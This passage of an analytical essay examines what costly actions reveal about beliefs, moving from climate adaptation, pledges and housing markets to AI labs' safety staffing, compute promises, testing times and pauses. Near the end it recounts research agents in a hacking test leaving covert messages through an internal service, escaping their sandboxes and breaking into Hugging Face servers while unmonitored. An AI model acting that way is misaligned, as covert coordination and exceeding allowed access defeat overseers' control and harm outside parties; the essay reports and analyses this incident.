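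Some of the precautions were also not free choices. A Dutch engineer who helped write the specifications for the Europipe, a gas pipeline to Germany that Shell and Exxon partly owned, said the companies included climate protections partly to win over the German authorities. Mobil's consultant wrote his assessment of the Nova Scotia project for the Canadian government. Shell's redesign is better evidence because the company's former chief offshore engineer said it was taking rising seas and higher waves seriously after a run of severe storms.

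### Protecting yourself and protecting everyone

An observer can infer far more about beliefs from adaptation than from mitigation. Adaptation, such as raising a platform, reduces the damage climate change does to whoever pays for the work, while mitigation, such as cutting emissions, reduces climate change itself, for everybody.

Suppose a coastal town thinks a flood would cost it $50 million and that a $5 million sea wall would prevent all the damage. It should build the wall if it puts the chance of a flood above 10%. If it spent the $5 million on cutting its own emissions instead, it might lower the chance of a flood by one part in a million. The threshold C/(eL) would then be 5/(0.000001 × 50), or 100,000. No probability can be higher than 1, so the town wouldn't cut its emissions even if it were certain of a flood. An observer who sees that the town hasn't built a wall can infer that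 it probably isn't worried or can't afford one, but its failure to cut emissions shows almost nothing about how likely it thinks a flood is.

A whole country bears more of the damage it causes, but still only a little. Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide does $200 of harm worldwide and a country suffers 2% of it. If the country cared only about itself, it would pay up to $4 to avoid emitting the tonne. If its leaders thought the harm was half as great, it would pay up to $2. Two governments with these different beliefs would have policies that look nearly identical, although one thinks climate change is twice as bad as the other does.

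A country that pays $50 a tonne to cut its emissions reveals more, but not necessarily a belief about the climate. It may care about foreigners, want cleaner air at home, or hope to persuade other countries to cut emissions too.

Florida's spending on adaptation differs sharply from what its law says about climate change. In 2021 the state set up a programme to protect communities from flooding and rising seas, and it has since awarded more than $1 billion in grants. In 2024 its governor, Ron DeSantis, signed a law that removed most mentions of climate change from the state's energy policy. Florida's leaders are spending money as if the sea will rise, although the law alone would suggest that they doubt the science.

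### Paris pledges and plans to drill

Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, almost every country agreed to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. The *Production Gap Report* (2025), by the Stockholm Environment Institute and two other research groups, compares those goals with the amount of coal, oil and gas that governments expect their countries to extract. It uses the plans and forecasts of 20 major producers to estimate that the world will produce 120% more fossil fuel in 2030 than is consistent with 1.5°C, and 77% more than is consistent with 2°C. The 2023 edition's estimates were 110% and 69%.

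We would expect the same plans from a government that believes in the danger but free-rides as from a sceptical one, so the plans don't show that governments disbelieve in it. An oil exporter gets the whole price of a barrel but suffers only a small part of the harm. It may also think that another exporter would sell the barrel if it didn't. AI labs use the same argument to justify building AI. Paris pledges cover only emissions inside a country's own borders, so Norway can cut its emissions at home and still sell oil abroad without breaking its pledge.

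The plans do give fairly good evidence that these governments expect other countries to break their climate promises, or at least to keep them late. A government that invests in an oil field due to produce in 2040 expects people to be buying plenty of oil then. If its customers kept their promises, many of these investments would lose money.

Governments give clearer evidence of what they believe about the climate itself when they protect their own people. The Netherlands, much of which lies below sea level, has a dedicated fund of more than €1 billion a year for flood defence and fresh water, and its planners use sea-level forecasts that look decades ahead. Such a budget is hard to explain unless Dutch officials believe the forecasts.

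Spending on other people's protection is weaker evidence of what the spender believes. The UN Environment Programme estimated in its *Adaptation Gap Report* (2025) that developing countries will need $310 billion to $365 billion a year for adaptation by 2035. Richer countries and development banks gave or lent them $26 billion in public money for it in 2023, down from $28 billion the year before. The shortfall mostly reflects how much rich governments care about protecting foreigners, so it doesn't show that they doubt the danger. Poor countries' own small adaptation budgets show little about belief either, because many can't afford sea walls.

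### Companies that promised and then retreated

Many companies made climate promises around 2020 and have since dropped or weakened them. BP said in 2020 that it would reach net zero emissions by 2050 and cut its oil and gas production by 40% by 2030. In 2023 it reduced the planned cut to 25%. In February 2025 it abandoned the cut, decided to raise production, and reduced its planned spending on low-carbon energy by more than $5 billion a year. In early 2026 it wrote billions of dollars off the value of its low-carbon businesses. In December 2025 ExxonMobil, which had never gone as far as BP, reduced its planned lower-emission investments through 2030 from $30 billion to $20 billion.

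In December 2024 and January 2025, the six largest American banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, whose members had promised to align their lending with net-zero emissions by 2050. Several big European and Asian banks followed, and the alliance closed in October 2025.

These companies are very unlikely to have become less worried about the climate. Nothing that scientists learned between 2020 and 2025 made warming look less dangerous, and 2024 was the hottest year on record. But the companies' promises became harder to keep, because Russia's invasion of Ukraine made oil and gas more profitable, higher interest rates made wind farms more expensive to build, and Republican politicians in the United States attacked banks that favoured green lending.

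This suggests we should have inferred little from the original promises. In 2021 investors and customers were praising climate pledges, so a bank would have joined the alliance whether or not its directors were worried about warming. By 2025 membership had become a political liability, and most banks would have left whether or not their directors were worried. As evidence of the directors' beliefs, both decisions have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Staying until the alliance closed was somewhat better evidence of worry, though European banks faced less political pressure to leave.

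BP is a harder case because it spent real money on wind, solar and biogas. But it expected to profit from them as demand for oil fell. It was betting on how quickly customers would change, and it stopped when it lost confidence in that bet. AI labs have also made promises that later became hard to keep, and an observer should ask what each lab was giving up when it made the promise.

### What investors in weather believe

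People who buy houses or financial contracts can lose money if they are wrong about the climate. Economists have used these purchases to study beliefs more directly than they could from companies' promises.

*Market Expectations of a Warming Climate* (Schlenker and Taylor, 2019) studies contracts that pay out according to the temperature at airports in eight American cities. The summer contracts count "cooling degree days", the number of degrees Fahrenheit by which a day's average temperature exceeds 65°F, so a day that averages 85°F counts as 20. The contract adds these up over a month and pays $20 for each. If a trader buys a July contract at 300 degree days and the total is 330, he makes $600. A similar contract for winter counts the degrees below 65°F. Insurers and energy companies use the contracts to protect themselves against unusual weather, and speculators trade them too.

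Schlenker and Taylor looked at prices about four weeks before the start of each month. Nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day that far ahead, so a price at that point reflects what traders think is normal for the season. They estimated how the price changed from 2001 to 2020, comparing each city and month only with itself. Expected cooling degree days rose by about 2.4 a year for each summer month, and expected heating degree days fell by about 1 a year for each winter month. Actual degree days changed a little faster, by 3 and 2 a year, but they vary so much from year to year that the difference could easily be chance.

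Traders seem to have followed the science rather than relying only on past temperatures. Prices had changed more in some cities and months than in others, and Schlenker and Taylor found that climate models explained this pattern better than local temperature records did. Traders also expected colder Februaries in the north-east. The older climate models hadn't predicted these, but researchers had recently linked such cold spells to changes in the polar vortex, a mass of cold air that circulates around the Arctic.

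Traders were therefore betting on warming at roughly the rate that scientists forecast, while fewer than half of Americans in a 2016 survey thought that humans were causing it. But few people trade these contracts, especially weeks ahead, and the exchange has closed the market for several cities as a result. The contracts also cover only the next few weeks. As a column on BloombergQuint pointed out, a trader might accept that summers are getting hotter and still doubt the worst forecasts for the end of the century.

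### What house prices show

Houses last long enough that their prices can show what buyers believe about the distant future. *Disaster on the Horizon* (Bernstein, Gustafson and Lewis, 2017) examined more than 460,000 sales of American homes within a quarter of a mile of the coast between 2007 and 2016. It counted a home as exposed if six feet of sea-level rise would flood it at high tide, and compared exposed homes with unexposed ones that sold in the same month and postal area, had the same number of bedrooms, and were at a similar height and distance from the beach. Exposed homes sold for about 7% less, and the discount was larger for homes that would flood sooner.

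| Rise in the sea that would flood the home | Discount |
|---|---|
| 1 foot | 14.7% |
| 2–3 feet | 13.8% |
| 4–5 feet | 7.8% |
| 6 feet | 4.4% |

The low-lying homes might have been worse in some other way, such as being damp. Bernstein and colleagues checked this by comparing rents. Tenants will have moved out long before the sea arrives, so they care only about how pleasant the home is now. Rents were no lower in exposed homes, which suggests that buyers were paying less because of future flooding.

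The average discount differed greatly between types of buyer. Homes exposed to sea-level rise sold at a 10% discount when people bought them as an investment or a second home. When people bought exposed homes to live in, they paid about the same price as for unexposed ones, except in areas where residents were very worried about climate change, where the discount was 8.5%. After scientists published higher forecasts of sea-level rise around 2014, the discount grew from 8.7% to 14.8% for investors' homes but didn't grow for people's own homes.

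Baldauf, Garlappi and Yannelis (2020), in *Does Climate Change Affect Real Estate Prices?*, explain such differences by sorting. In their model, people like to live among neighbours who share their views, so "believers" and "deniers" settle in different places and prices in each place reflect the views of its own buyers. They matched home sales with a survey of climate opinion in each county. Where the share of believers was one standard deviation above the national average, homes that scientists expect to be underwater sold for about 7% less. They can't tell whether the believers are overreacting, the deniers are underreacting, or both.

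Other economists have found a much smaller discount. Murfin and Spiegel (2020), in *Is the Risk of Sea Level Rise Capitalized in Residential Real Estate?*, compared homes at the same height and distance from the sea that could face flooding at very different times because the land is sinking in some parts of the coast and rising in others. They found almost no difference in price, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out a large one. Baldauf and colleagues reply that land is sinking fastest in places such as Texas and Louisiana, where many buyers don't believe in climate change. If they are right, both results could be correct, but a small discount could show either that buyers in general think the risk is small or that the people who think so have bought the riskiest homes.

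Buyers may also expect the government to protect them. *Does Market Price Sea Level Rise Risk?* (Lee and Zheng, 2023) studies floods that occur at high tide without any storm, which are becoming more common as the sea rises. Each extra day of such flooding in a year lowered local house prices by only 0.08%. At the average of 5.5 days a year, that is 0.43%, or about $2,000 on a typical home. Rents fell by about three times as large a percentage. Floods also made residents more likely to say that the president and local officials should do more about global warming, and prices didn't fall at all in states where support for government action was strongest. Lee and Zheng think people worry without paying less for the house because they expect this protection.

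Prices can also lag behind beliefs. In the parts of Florida most exposed to sea level rise, home sales fell after 2013 but prices started to fall only years later, according to the NBER's *Residential Property Markets and Exposure to Rising Sea Level* (2020). The researchers, Keys and Mulder, suggest that buyers had become more pessimistic than sellers, so fewer could agree on a price. Someone who looked only at prices in those years would have thought nobody was worried.

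The length of the investment matters too. In *Sea Level Rise and Municipal Bond Yields*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Gustafson and colleagues (2019) found that investors began to demand higher interest on bonds from coastal school districts after scientists raised their sea level forecasts in 2013. The difference was small, and the researchers concluded that investors don't expect flooding to make many districts default soon. Investors could still believe that the sea will eventually submerge the schools, since they expect to get their money back before then.

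I think these studies together show that many long-term investors believe in rising seas. The studies don't give a number for what "the market" believes, because a home's price depends on who buys it, whom they expect to pay for the damage, and how soon they plan to sell.

### What carries over to AI

The distinction between adaptation and mitigation also applies well to AI. A lab that believed its own models might try to break out would have a selfish reason to prepare, because an escape would bring lawsuits and drive away customers. The closest equivalent to Mobil's half-metre would be an assumption in a technical plan, such as a network design that treats the company's own models as possible intruders. Engineers write such plans to make things work, so the plans would be better evidence than a speech. But they would be evidence mainly about ordinary break-outs, which any sensible lab would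 plan for, whether or not it feared extinction, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

A town can build a wall for itself, but a lab can't protect only its own staff from an AI that kills everyone. Any precaution that works against such an AI would protect the whole world, so it resembles an emission cut. But there are only a few frontier labs, so a leading lab may control a substantial part of the danger, while one town's emissions barely affect the climate. In the two-lab example, racing at least showed that a lab put the risk below 30%, whereas a town's failure to cut its emissions shows nothing about its beliefs. So a lab's failure to take precautions is stronger evidence of what it believes than a town's failure to cut emissions, and weaker evidence than a homeowner's failure to avoid a flood plain.

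Market prices are much less useful for inferring beliefs about catastrophic AI risk than about climate change. A weather contract pays out at the end of the month, but no insurance policy or futures contract could pay out after human extinction, and interest rates reflect both fear of disaster and hope of growth. Prices could be more useful for smaller disasters. An insurer would survive a huge AI-driven cyberattack and have to pay claims, so the price of cover could show how likely insurers think such an attack is.

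The danger of AI is also hard to separate from its benefits. Economists could compare two similar houses, only one of which would flood, and use rents to check that the houses were equally pleasant to live in today. But nobody can buy shares in an AI company with Anthropic's products and none of the risk. If investors became more afraid of AI and more excited about it in the same week, the share price might not move.

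People who worry little about rising seas are more likely to buy beach houses, and people who worry little about AI may be more likely to found or invest in labs. Because of this sorting, an observer who looked only at either group would underestimate how worried everyone else is.

Documents will probably be the best evidence, but they may take a long time to appear. Reporters found Exxon's 1977 warnings only 38 years later, partly in collections at a university and, as the Los Angeles Times (2015) explains, at a museum in Calgary. Labs' emails may come out sooner, because the labs are already fighting lawsuits. Researchers can also search large archives much faster than they could in 2015. Franta, Patakota and Rutherford, in *Assessing early oil industry awareness of the impacts of fossil fuels*, used an AI agent to search historical papers and found that oil companies knew by the 1980s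 that warming could harm coral reefs. However, lab executives know what happened to Exxon and may be careful about what they write down.

Supran and colleagues could grade Exxon's forecasts because they had four decades of temperature records, and the company's scientists agreed with almost everyone else in their field. Nobody could grade AI labs' private risk estimates this way, even if the labs' internal emails became public. AI researchers disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe, and one run of history can't prove an estimate of 2% or 25% right or wrong. An oil executive who dismissed warming in 1999 was contradicting his own scientists, but a lab head who tells colleagues that the danger is small may simply agree with a different group of experts.

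## Do safety staffing and spending show how much a lab worries?

Labs' internal documents may take years to become public, but outsiders can already estimate how many people a lab employs on safety and how much money and computing power it gives them. Critics often treat these figures as a measure of how worried the lab is. If a lab warns of extinction but assigns 3% of its staff to preventing it, they conclude that the warning is insincere.

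### How many people work on safety

The best-known count of safety staff is in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg opinion column published in March (Olson, 2026). The labs wouldn't give Olson their numbers, so she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people doing safety work. It found 373 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, which together employ more than 11,000 people, according to the full text in Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* That is at most 3.4% of their staff. The count doesn't cover Meta.

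Glass.ai's estimates could be too high or too low. It included anyone who might work on making AI safe, even temporary fellows, people who report bugs for rewards, and staff with titles as vague as "member of technical staff". It probably also missed people whose public profiles don't mention safety. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low. Anthropic said its figure, 119, "materially understates" how many of its staff work on reducing risks from advanced AI, because safety is part of every key team's job. None of the three offered a better number. If Glass.ai found only half of the safety staff, the true share would still be below 7%.

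The labs vary widely around the average. Anthropic had roughly 1,500 employees that month, so 119 people would be about 8% of its staff. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an anonymous digest of the column, relays reports of two or three safety staff at xAI and about 200 at OpenAI, which would be a little over 4% of OpenAI's 4,500 employees. Mentat doesn't explain where these figures come from, but if they were comparable with Glass.ai's, only about 50 safety staff would be left for Google DeepMind. The xAI figure is consistent with the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

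For the same index, the institute asked companies how many full-time technical staff each of their safety teams had. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but gave no numbers. Z.ai, a Chinese company, answered "10+", all of them working on the safety of current products.

A lab that doesn't publish the size of its safety staff probably expects the number to disappoint people, since it could win praise by publishing a number far higher than Olson's column suggested. But it might instead be worried about helping rivals recruit its staff, or about starting an argument over whom to count.

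### What the labs advertise and publish

In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, a study for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) sorted by type the jobs that four labs were advertising in early March 2026. Sales and related jobs had become the largest category at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
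| Sales and related, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Sales and related, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| Helping customers adopt AI (part of sales), March 2026 | 11% | 17% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

The figures show that both companies expected to sell a lot more AI, and so believed in its power. They show much less about whether the companies thought it dangerous, because the study has no separate figure for safety jobs. As Denain and Hutcheson point out, job openings also don't measure current staff, and one advert may lead to ten hires or none. A company with a settled research team and a new sales force would advertise mostly sales jobs, however worried it was.

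What labs publish is another measure of their priorities. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, and had an AI model judge from each title whether the work was about safety. He estimated that the share of safety work rose over time at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for caution of the three.

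Readers of the forum version of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* found several problems. Finke undercounted Anthropic's safety work because he missed a separate site where the company posts much of its alignment research. Google DeepMind publishes many papers on other sciences, which makes its safety share look small. Most importantly, labs rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, because rivals could copy it. A lab could devote 95% of its research effort to secret capabilities work, publish only its safety research, and score 100% on Finke's measure. Finke himself doubts that the measure has much to do with what he wanted to know.

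### How much computing power goes to safety

Headcounts also miss most of the money. In July 2026 OpenAI advertised for a researcher on biological and chemical risks at a base salary of $295,000 to $445,000, according to Axios' *Help wanted* (2026). If each of the 373 people Glass.ai counted cost $2 million a year, including shares and bonuses, together they would cost about $750 million a year. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $750 million a week, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. To know how much a lab puts into safety, an outsider therefore needs to know what share of its chips the safety researchers get to use.

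In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI said that superintelligence could lead to human extinction, that it might arrive within the decade, and that nobody knew how to control it. The company set up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, to solve the problem in four years. It promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the work.

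The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose that this came to 100 units a year, and that OpenAI's total use then tripled every year, which is about how fast Epoch AI finds its spending on computing power growing. The pledge never stated whether the 20% applied each year or to the four years together, so two readings are possible:

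| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Share of all four years' computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2% |
| 20 units in total, 5 a year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

OpenAI could also have saved most of the 20 units for the last year. A source in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (Kahn, 2024) said the team never learned which version the company meant.

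On either reading in the table, OpenAI appears to have fallen short. Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20%. Managers routinely rejected its requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets, and the shortage held up its more ambitious projects. The team still published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. According to Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* reported in 2026 that the team had received about 1% to 2% of the company's computing power, on the oldest hardware.

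OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it, when Sutskever and Leike resigned. About 25 people moved to other parts of the company. OpenAI didn't answer Kahn's questions. It could argue that the 2023 announcement dedicated the computing power to the problem rather than to one team, and that it expected many teams to contribute. But it would then have to show how much computing power those other teams used, which it hasn't published.

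The promise was weak evidence of worry. OpenAI gave up nothing when it made the promise, which helped it recruit and was too vague for anyone to prove a breach. The rejected requests are better evidence, because managers were dividing scarce chips without expecting outsiders to find out. But managers may have believed the danger was real and rejected the requests because they doubted the team's research would reduce it. In their reply to Leike's criticism, Altman and Brockman favoured rigorous testing of models under development over theoretical work on controlling future ones.

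Office politics also seems to have played a part. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and lost his influence, though another said it had been bad from the start. OpenAI's leaders are unlikely to have become less worried about extinction that month, so a drop in the team's computing power would mainly reflect Sutskever's loss of influence.

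### When a lab dissolves a safety team

OpenAI has since closed other teams. In February 2026 it disbanded its seven-person Mission Alignment team, which had existed for 16 months and was supposed to make sure that the company's work benefited humanity. The team's leader became "chief futurist", according to Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), an anonymous article otherwise hostile to the labs. OpenAI also fired three safety researchers in October, as Zvi Mowshowitz mentions in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*.

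A lab can close a team without ending its work. In 2024, OpenAI said that it had moved the superalignment researchers into its main research division. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, considered the possibility that their work would continue there, though he thought critics had good reason to be sceptical. Researchers who sit with the people training a model can find problems sooner and may be able to change how it is trained, but they may also find it harder to object when their own managers want to release it.

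Two years later, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had projects on interpretability, oversight and control, faithful reasoning and automated alignment research, so alignment research had survived the reorganisation. But when the *New Yorker* asked to speak to people at OpenAI working on existential safety, a company representative answered, "That's not, like, a thing," according to Tech Brew. The representative may not have recognised the phrase, though that would be surprising, because OpenAI had put the subject at the centre of a public announcement in 2023.

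An outsider can't tell a reorganisation from a cut by counting teams. They would need to know whether the same people still work on the same problems a year later, and how many chips they have. Anthropic's claim that it spreads safety work across all its teams is hard to check for the same reason, since it could say this just as easily if few people were doing the work.

### How much should a worried lab spend?

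Even if we knew exactly what a lab spent on safety, we would still need a theory of how spending depends on belief. As before, p is the lab's estimate of the risk and L is its loss in a disaster. Suppose that spending s billion dollars on safety reduces the risk to a fraction exp(−ks) of its original level, where k measures how effective the work is. Each billion then removes about 63% of the remaining risk if k is 1, 86% if k is 2, and 10% if k is 0.1.

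The lab wants to make its expected loss plus its spending as small as possible:

pL·exp(−ks) + s

It should keep spending until the last dollar lowers the expected loss by exactly one dollar. That happens when pkL·exp(−ks) = 1, so the best spend is

s = ln(pkL)/k

and if pkL is below 1, the lab should spend nothing. With L at $100 billion, the formula gives these budgets:

| The lab's estimate of the risk (p) | Safety work pays poorly (k = 0.1) | k = 1 | Safety work pays well (k = 2) |
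|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | nothing | $0.7 billion | $0.7 billion |
| 5% | nothing | $1.6 billion | $1.15 billion |
| 10% | nothing | $2.3 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 25% | $9.2 billion | $3.2 billion | $2.0 billion |

When k is 1, a lab that thinks the risk is 25% spends only twice as much as one that thinks it is 5%, because the first few billion dollars remove most of the danger and further spending helps little. A lab's spending can depend more on whether it thinks its safety research works than on how much risk it sees. If two labs both put the risk at 10%, one might spend $2.3 billion because it trusts its research, while the other spends nothing because it doesn't. One commenter on Finke's post argues that nothing the labs are doing could prevent extinction. A lab that agreed would have no reason to fund safety teams, even if it thought disaster was likely.

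An outsider who doesn't know k can still calculate the lowest risk estimate that would justify a budget. Rearranging the formula gives p = exp(ks)/(kL), which is at least about 2.7 × s/L for any k. A lab that spends $1.6 billion purely to protect its own $100 billion must put the risk at 4.3% or more. The formula gives no useful upper limit.

Spending also depends only weakly on the stakes. If the lab with a 5% estimate and k = 1 counted $10 trillion of losses to society instead of its own $100 billion, it would spend $6.2 billion, less than four times as much. The lower bound on p would fall a hundredfold, as in the earlier example.

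The lab's total budget doesn't appear in the formula, so safety spending as a percentage of that budget can mislead. A lab that needs $1.6 billion of safety work spends 40% of a $4 billion budget on it but 4% of a $40 billion budget, even if it is equally worried in both cases. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing power and infrastructure in 2023, and by late 2026 it was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year. Its safety share could have fallen a long way in that time without anybody there becoming less concerned.

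Critics can reasonably reply that if every new model needs fresh testing, and testing a model ten times larger takes ten times as much computing power, then the cost of safety grows with the budget, and a falling share of spending on safety does mean less protection. Which view is right depends on how much of the safety work done on one model carries over to the next. A method for reading a model's internal workings might carry over with little extra work, while a search for dangerous behaviour has to start again with each model.

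### What counts as safety work

The formula assumes that the lab spends on safety only to avoid a catastrophe, but much of the work that labs call safety has other purposes. Glass.ai counted people who keep AI from sending users into psychosis alongside those who try to align it with human values. Fear of lawsuits would lead a company to try to prevent psychosis even if it thought extinction was impossible.

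Other counts categorise safety jobs differently. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, a newsletter's analysis of job adverts, puts alignment and interpretability under research, and groups AI safety with computer security and the policing of users' behaviour. Using its safety category to measure fear of catastrophe would mean counting network security engineers and leaving out people who study whether a superintelligence would obey. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours has listed 39 open roles at Anthropic and 28 at Google DeepMind under safety, policy and security together.

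Some safety jobs only involve communicating about safety. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI advertised several jobs explaining its safety work to the public, according to Marketing Brew's *AI brands are hiring to reshape narratives around safety*. Someone counting adverts that contain the word "safety" would take these as evidence of growing concern, but a lab that cared only about its reputation would have even more reason to hire such people.

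Spending is also hard to classify. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its parent nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, had made an initial commitment of $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", which includes independent testing and safety research. The foundation promised to invest at least $1 billion of it within a year of March 2026, but OpenAI's answer didn't specify how much would go to resilience. Putting the full $25 billion into the formula would imply that OpenAI was extremely worried, even though part of the money is for curing diseases.

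Safety work that also improves the product weakened the earlier bound on p, and it complicates this formula too. If each dollar earns back a fraction r in extra sales, the best spend becomes

s = ln(pkL/(1 − r))/k

With k = 1 and L = $100 billion again, a lab that puts the risk at 5% and earns nothing back from safety spending spends $1.6 billion. A lab that puts the risk at 1% but earns back 80 cents on each dollar spends the same amount. Their accounts would show identical safety spending, although the first lab thinks the risk is five times as high.

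An outsider would learn more from spending on the safety work with the least commercial use, such as deliberately training deceptive models to check whether tests catch them. The Future of Life Institute tried to isolate this work by asking companies to separate immediate product safety from longer-term research. Z.ai answered clearly, and OpenAI and Anthropic listed plenty of longer-term research, but without staff numbers nobody can compare the sizes of the two categories.

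### Levels and changes

Measuring changes over time avoids some of these problems. If Glass.ai misses half of a lab's safety staff in every count, its totals will be wrong, but it will still detect a rise of a third. Olson's column gives only one count. A second count by the same method would be more useful than a more accurate first count, provided that the lab hadn't renamed jobs or moved people between teams since the first.

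The timing of a change can also help to explain it. Axios reported on 15 July 2026 that labs were trying to strengthen their safety teams as their models became more powerful. OpenAI disclosed several days later that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so the labs weren't responding to that scandal. They may have been responding to the danger, to customers or to new laws. Epoch AI keeps a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's job adverts, which would let a researcher compare safety openings before and after the disclosure and distinguish research jobs from communications jobs.

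Because spending responds so weakly to belief, a large rise in spending would be strong evidence that a lab had become more worried, if nothing else had changed. Suppose the lab with $100 billion at stake doubled its safety budget from $1.6 billion to $3.2 billion. If k stayed at 1, the lab's estimate of the risk must have risen from 5% to almost 25%. Even if k had changed, the estimate would have to be at least 8.7%, twice the earlier minimum. But if the company's value had also doubled, to $200 billion, the minimum would still be 4.3%, and the lab might have increased its budget only because its owners had more to lose.

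## What do testing times, delayed releases and training pauses reveal?

A worried lab can give up time as well as money by testing a model for longer, releasing it later or pausing its training. Outsiders can often notice, because customers and rivals watch release dates closely.

### From months of testing to days

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months after training it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says it’s charting a "path to AGI"*, and released it in March 2023. Two years later the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the work, that OpenAI had recently given testers only days to assess new models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) relays their claim that the testing had also become less thorough. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that one tester called the rush "reckless" and that some researchers said OpenAI no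 longer rigorously checked whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon.

When Obsolete asked OpenAI about the report, a spokesperson pointed to the latest version of the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which precautions. A former employee told the newsletter that even inside the company it was hard to tell what OpenAI had promised and whether it had followed through.

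The six months and the days measure slightly different things. GPT-4's six months ran from the end of training to release, while the Financial Times reported how long testers had with a model. A lab can also start testing before training ends. OpenAI gave outside testers access to unfinished versions of its o1 models for about six weeks, from early August to mid-September 2024. Early testing leaves less to do before release, if the findings still apply to the released model.

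A lab can also cut its testing without becoming less worried, because a week's delay costs a large company more than a small one. The formula for the best safety budget works for time too. Keep p and L as before, let c be the cost of a week's delay, and suppose that T weeks of testing reduce the risk to a fraction exp(−kT) of its original level. The best testing time is then

T = ln(pkL/c)/k

Suppose that each week of testing removes 22% of the remaining risk (k = 0.25), and that the best time is 26 weeks to begin with. These figures are invented, and p and L stay the same throughout:

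| What changes | Best testing time |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 26 weeks |
| Delay costs 50 times as much | 10 weeks |
| Testing works four times as fast | 8 weeks |
| Both | 4 weeks |

So a lab that was just as worried as before could reasonably cut its testing from six months to one. The Financial Times reported testing times of days, which are harder to explain this way. For a lab to cut testing from four weeks to one, the cost of delay would have to rise by a further factor of about 20, or the lab's estimate of the risk would have to fall by the same factor.

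The public dates for 2026 models allow only a rough comparison. On 6 August, after a few days of evaluations, OpenAI concluded that its next flagship model, Astra, might have dangerous hacking abilities. It released the model about four weeks later, at the start of September. Those four weeks run from a worrying test result rather than the end of training, and OpenAI spent part of them building safeguards.

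### The attack that began as a test

By then OpenAI had learned that testing could itself be dangerous. The July attack on Hugging Face began in one of OpenAI's hacking tests of agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks on their own. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is the company's account of how it happened.

In May and June OpenAI trained several research models that it didn't plan to release. The agents worked in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers), and many weren't allowed to use the internet or contact each other. They discovered that they could leave each other messages as files in Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages, and they also used it to reach the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed both in late May, but the leaders who handled an Artifactory outage in early July didn't know about the messages. Their staff rebuilt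 the service, which happened to delete the messages, and OpenAI restarted its hacking tests.

The test that led to the attack, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks had rebuilt the message board by 8 July and were soon looking for answers on other companies' systems. On 10 July one found Hugging Face passwords that users had left exposed online. Over the next few days the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's security staff did not receive an alert until 19 July, after agents had been attacking OpenAI's own network for days.

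OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used this software on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. It later found that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI's choice of what to monitor is better evidence of its beliefs than a policy paper, because the company didn't expect outsiders to study the choice. It estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Suppose that the tests used $5 million of computing, that $1 million of monitoring would have removed 80% of the risk, and that a serious break-in would cost OpenAI $10 billion. By the earlier formula, p ≥ C/(eL), monitoring was worthwhile if the chance of a break-in was at least 0.0125%. If OpenAI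 weighed the decision at all, it must have thought a break-in extremely unlikely. More probably, nobody did the calculation, because the company considered training runs and its staff's own use of the models riskier than tests.

### The August pause

OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then let each piece of work resume once it met new security rules. On 18 August it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, and OpenAI's products stayed on sale throughout.

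In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure. Calculating a bound on its beliefs therefore takes four assumptions:

- OpenAI was spending about as much on computing as Anthropic did that quarter, roughly $750 million a week.
- The pause wasted a fifth of that for two weeks, or $300 million.
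- The pause and the work done during it halved the risk of whatever disaster OpenAI had in mind.
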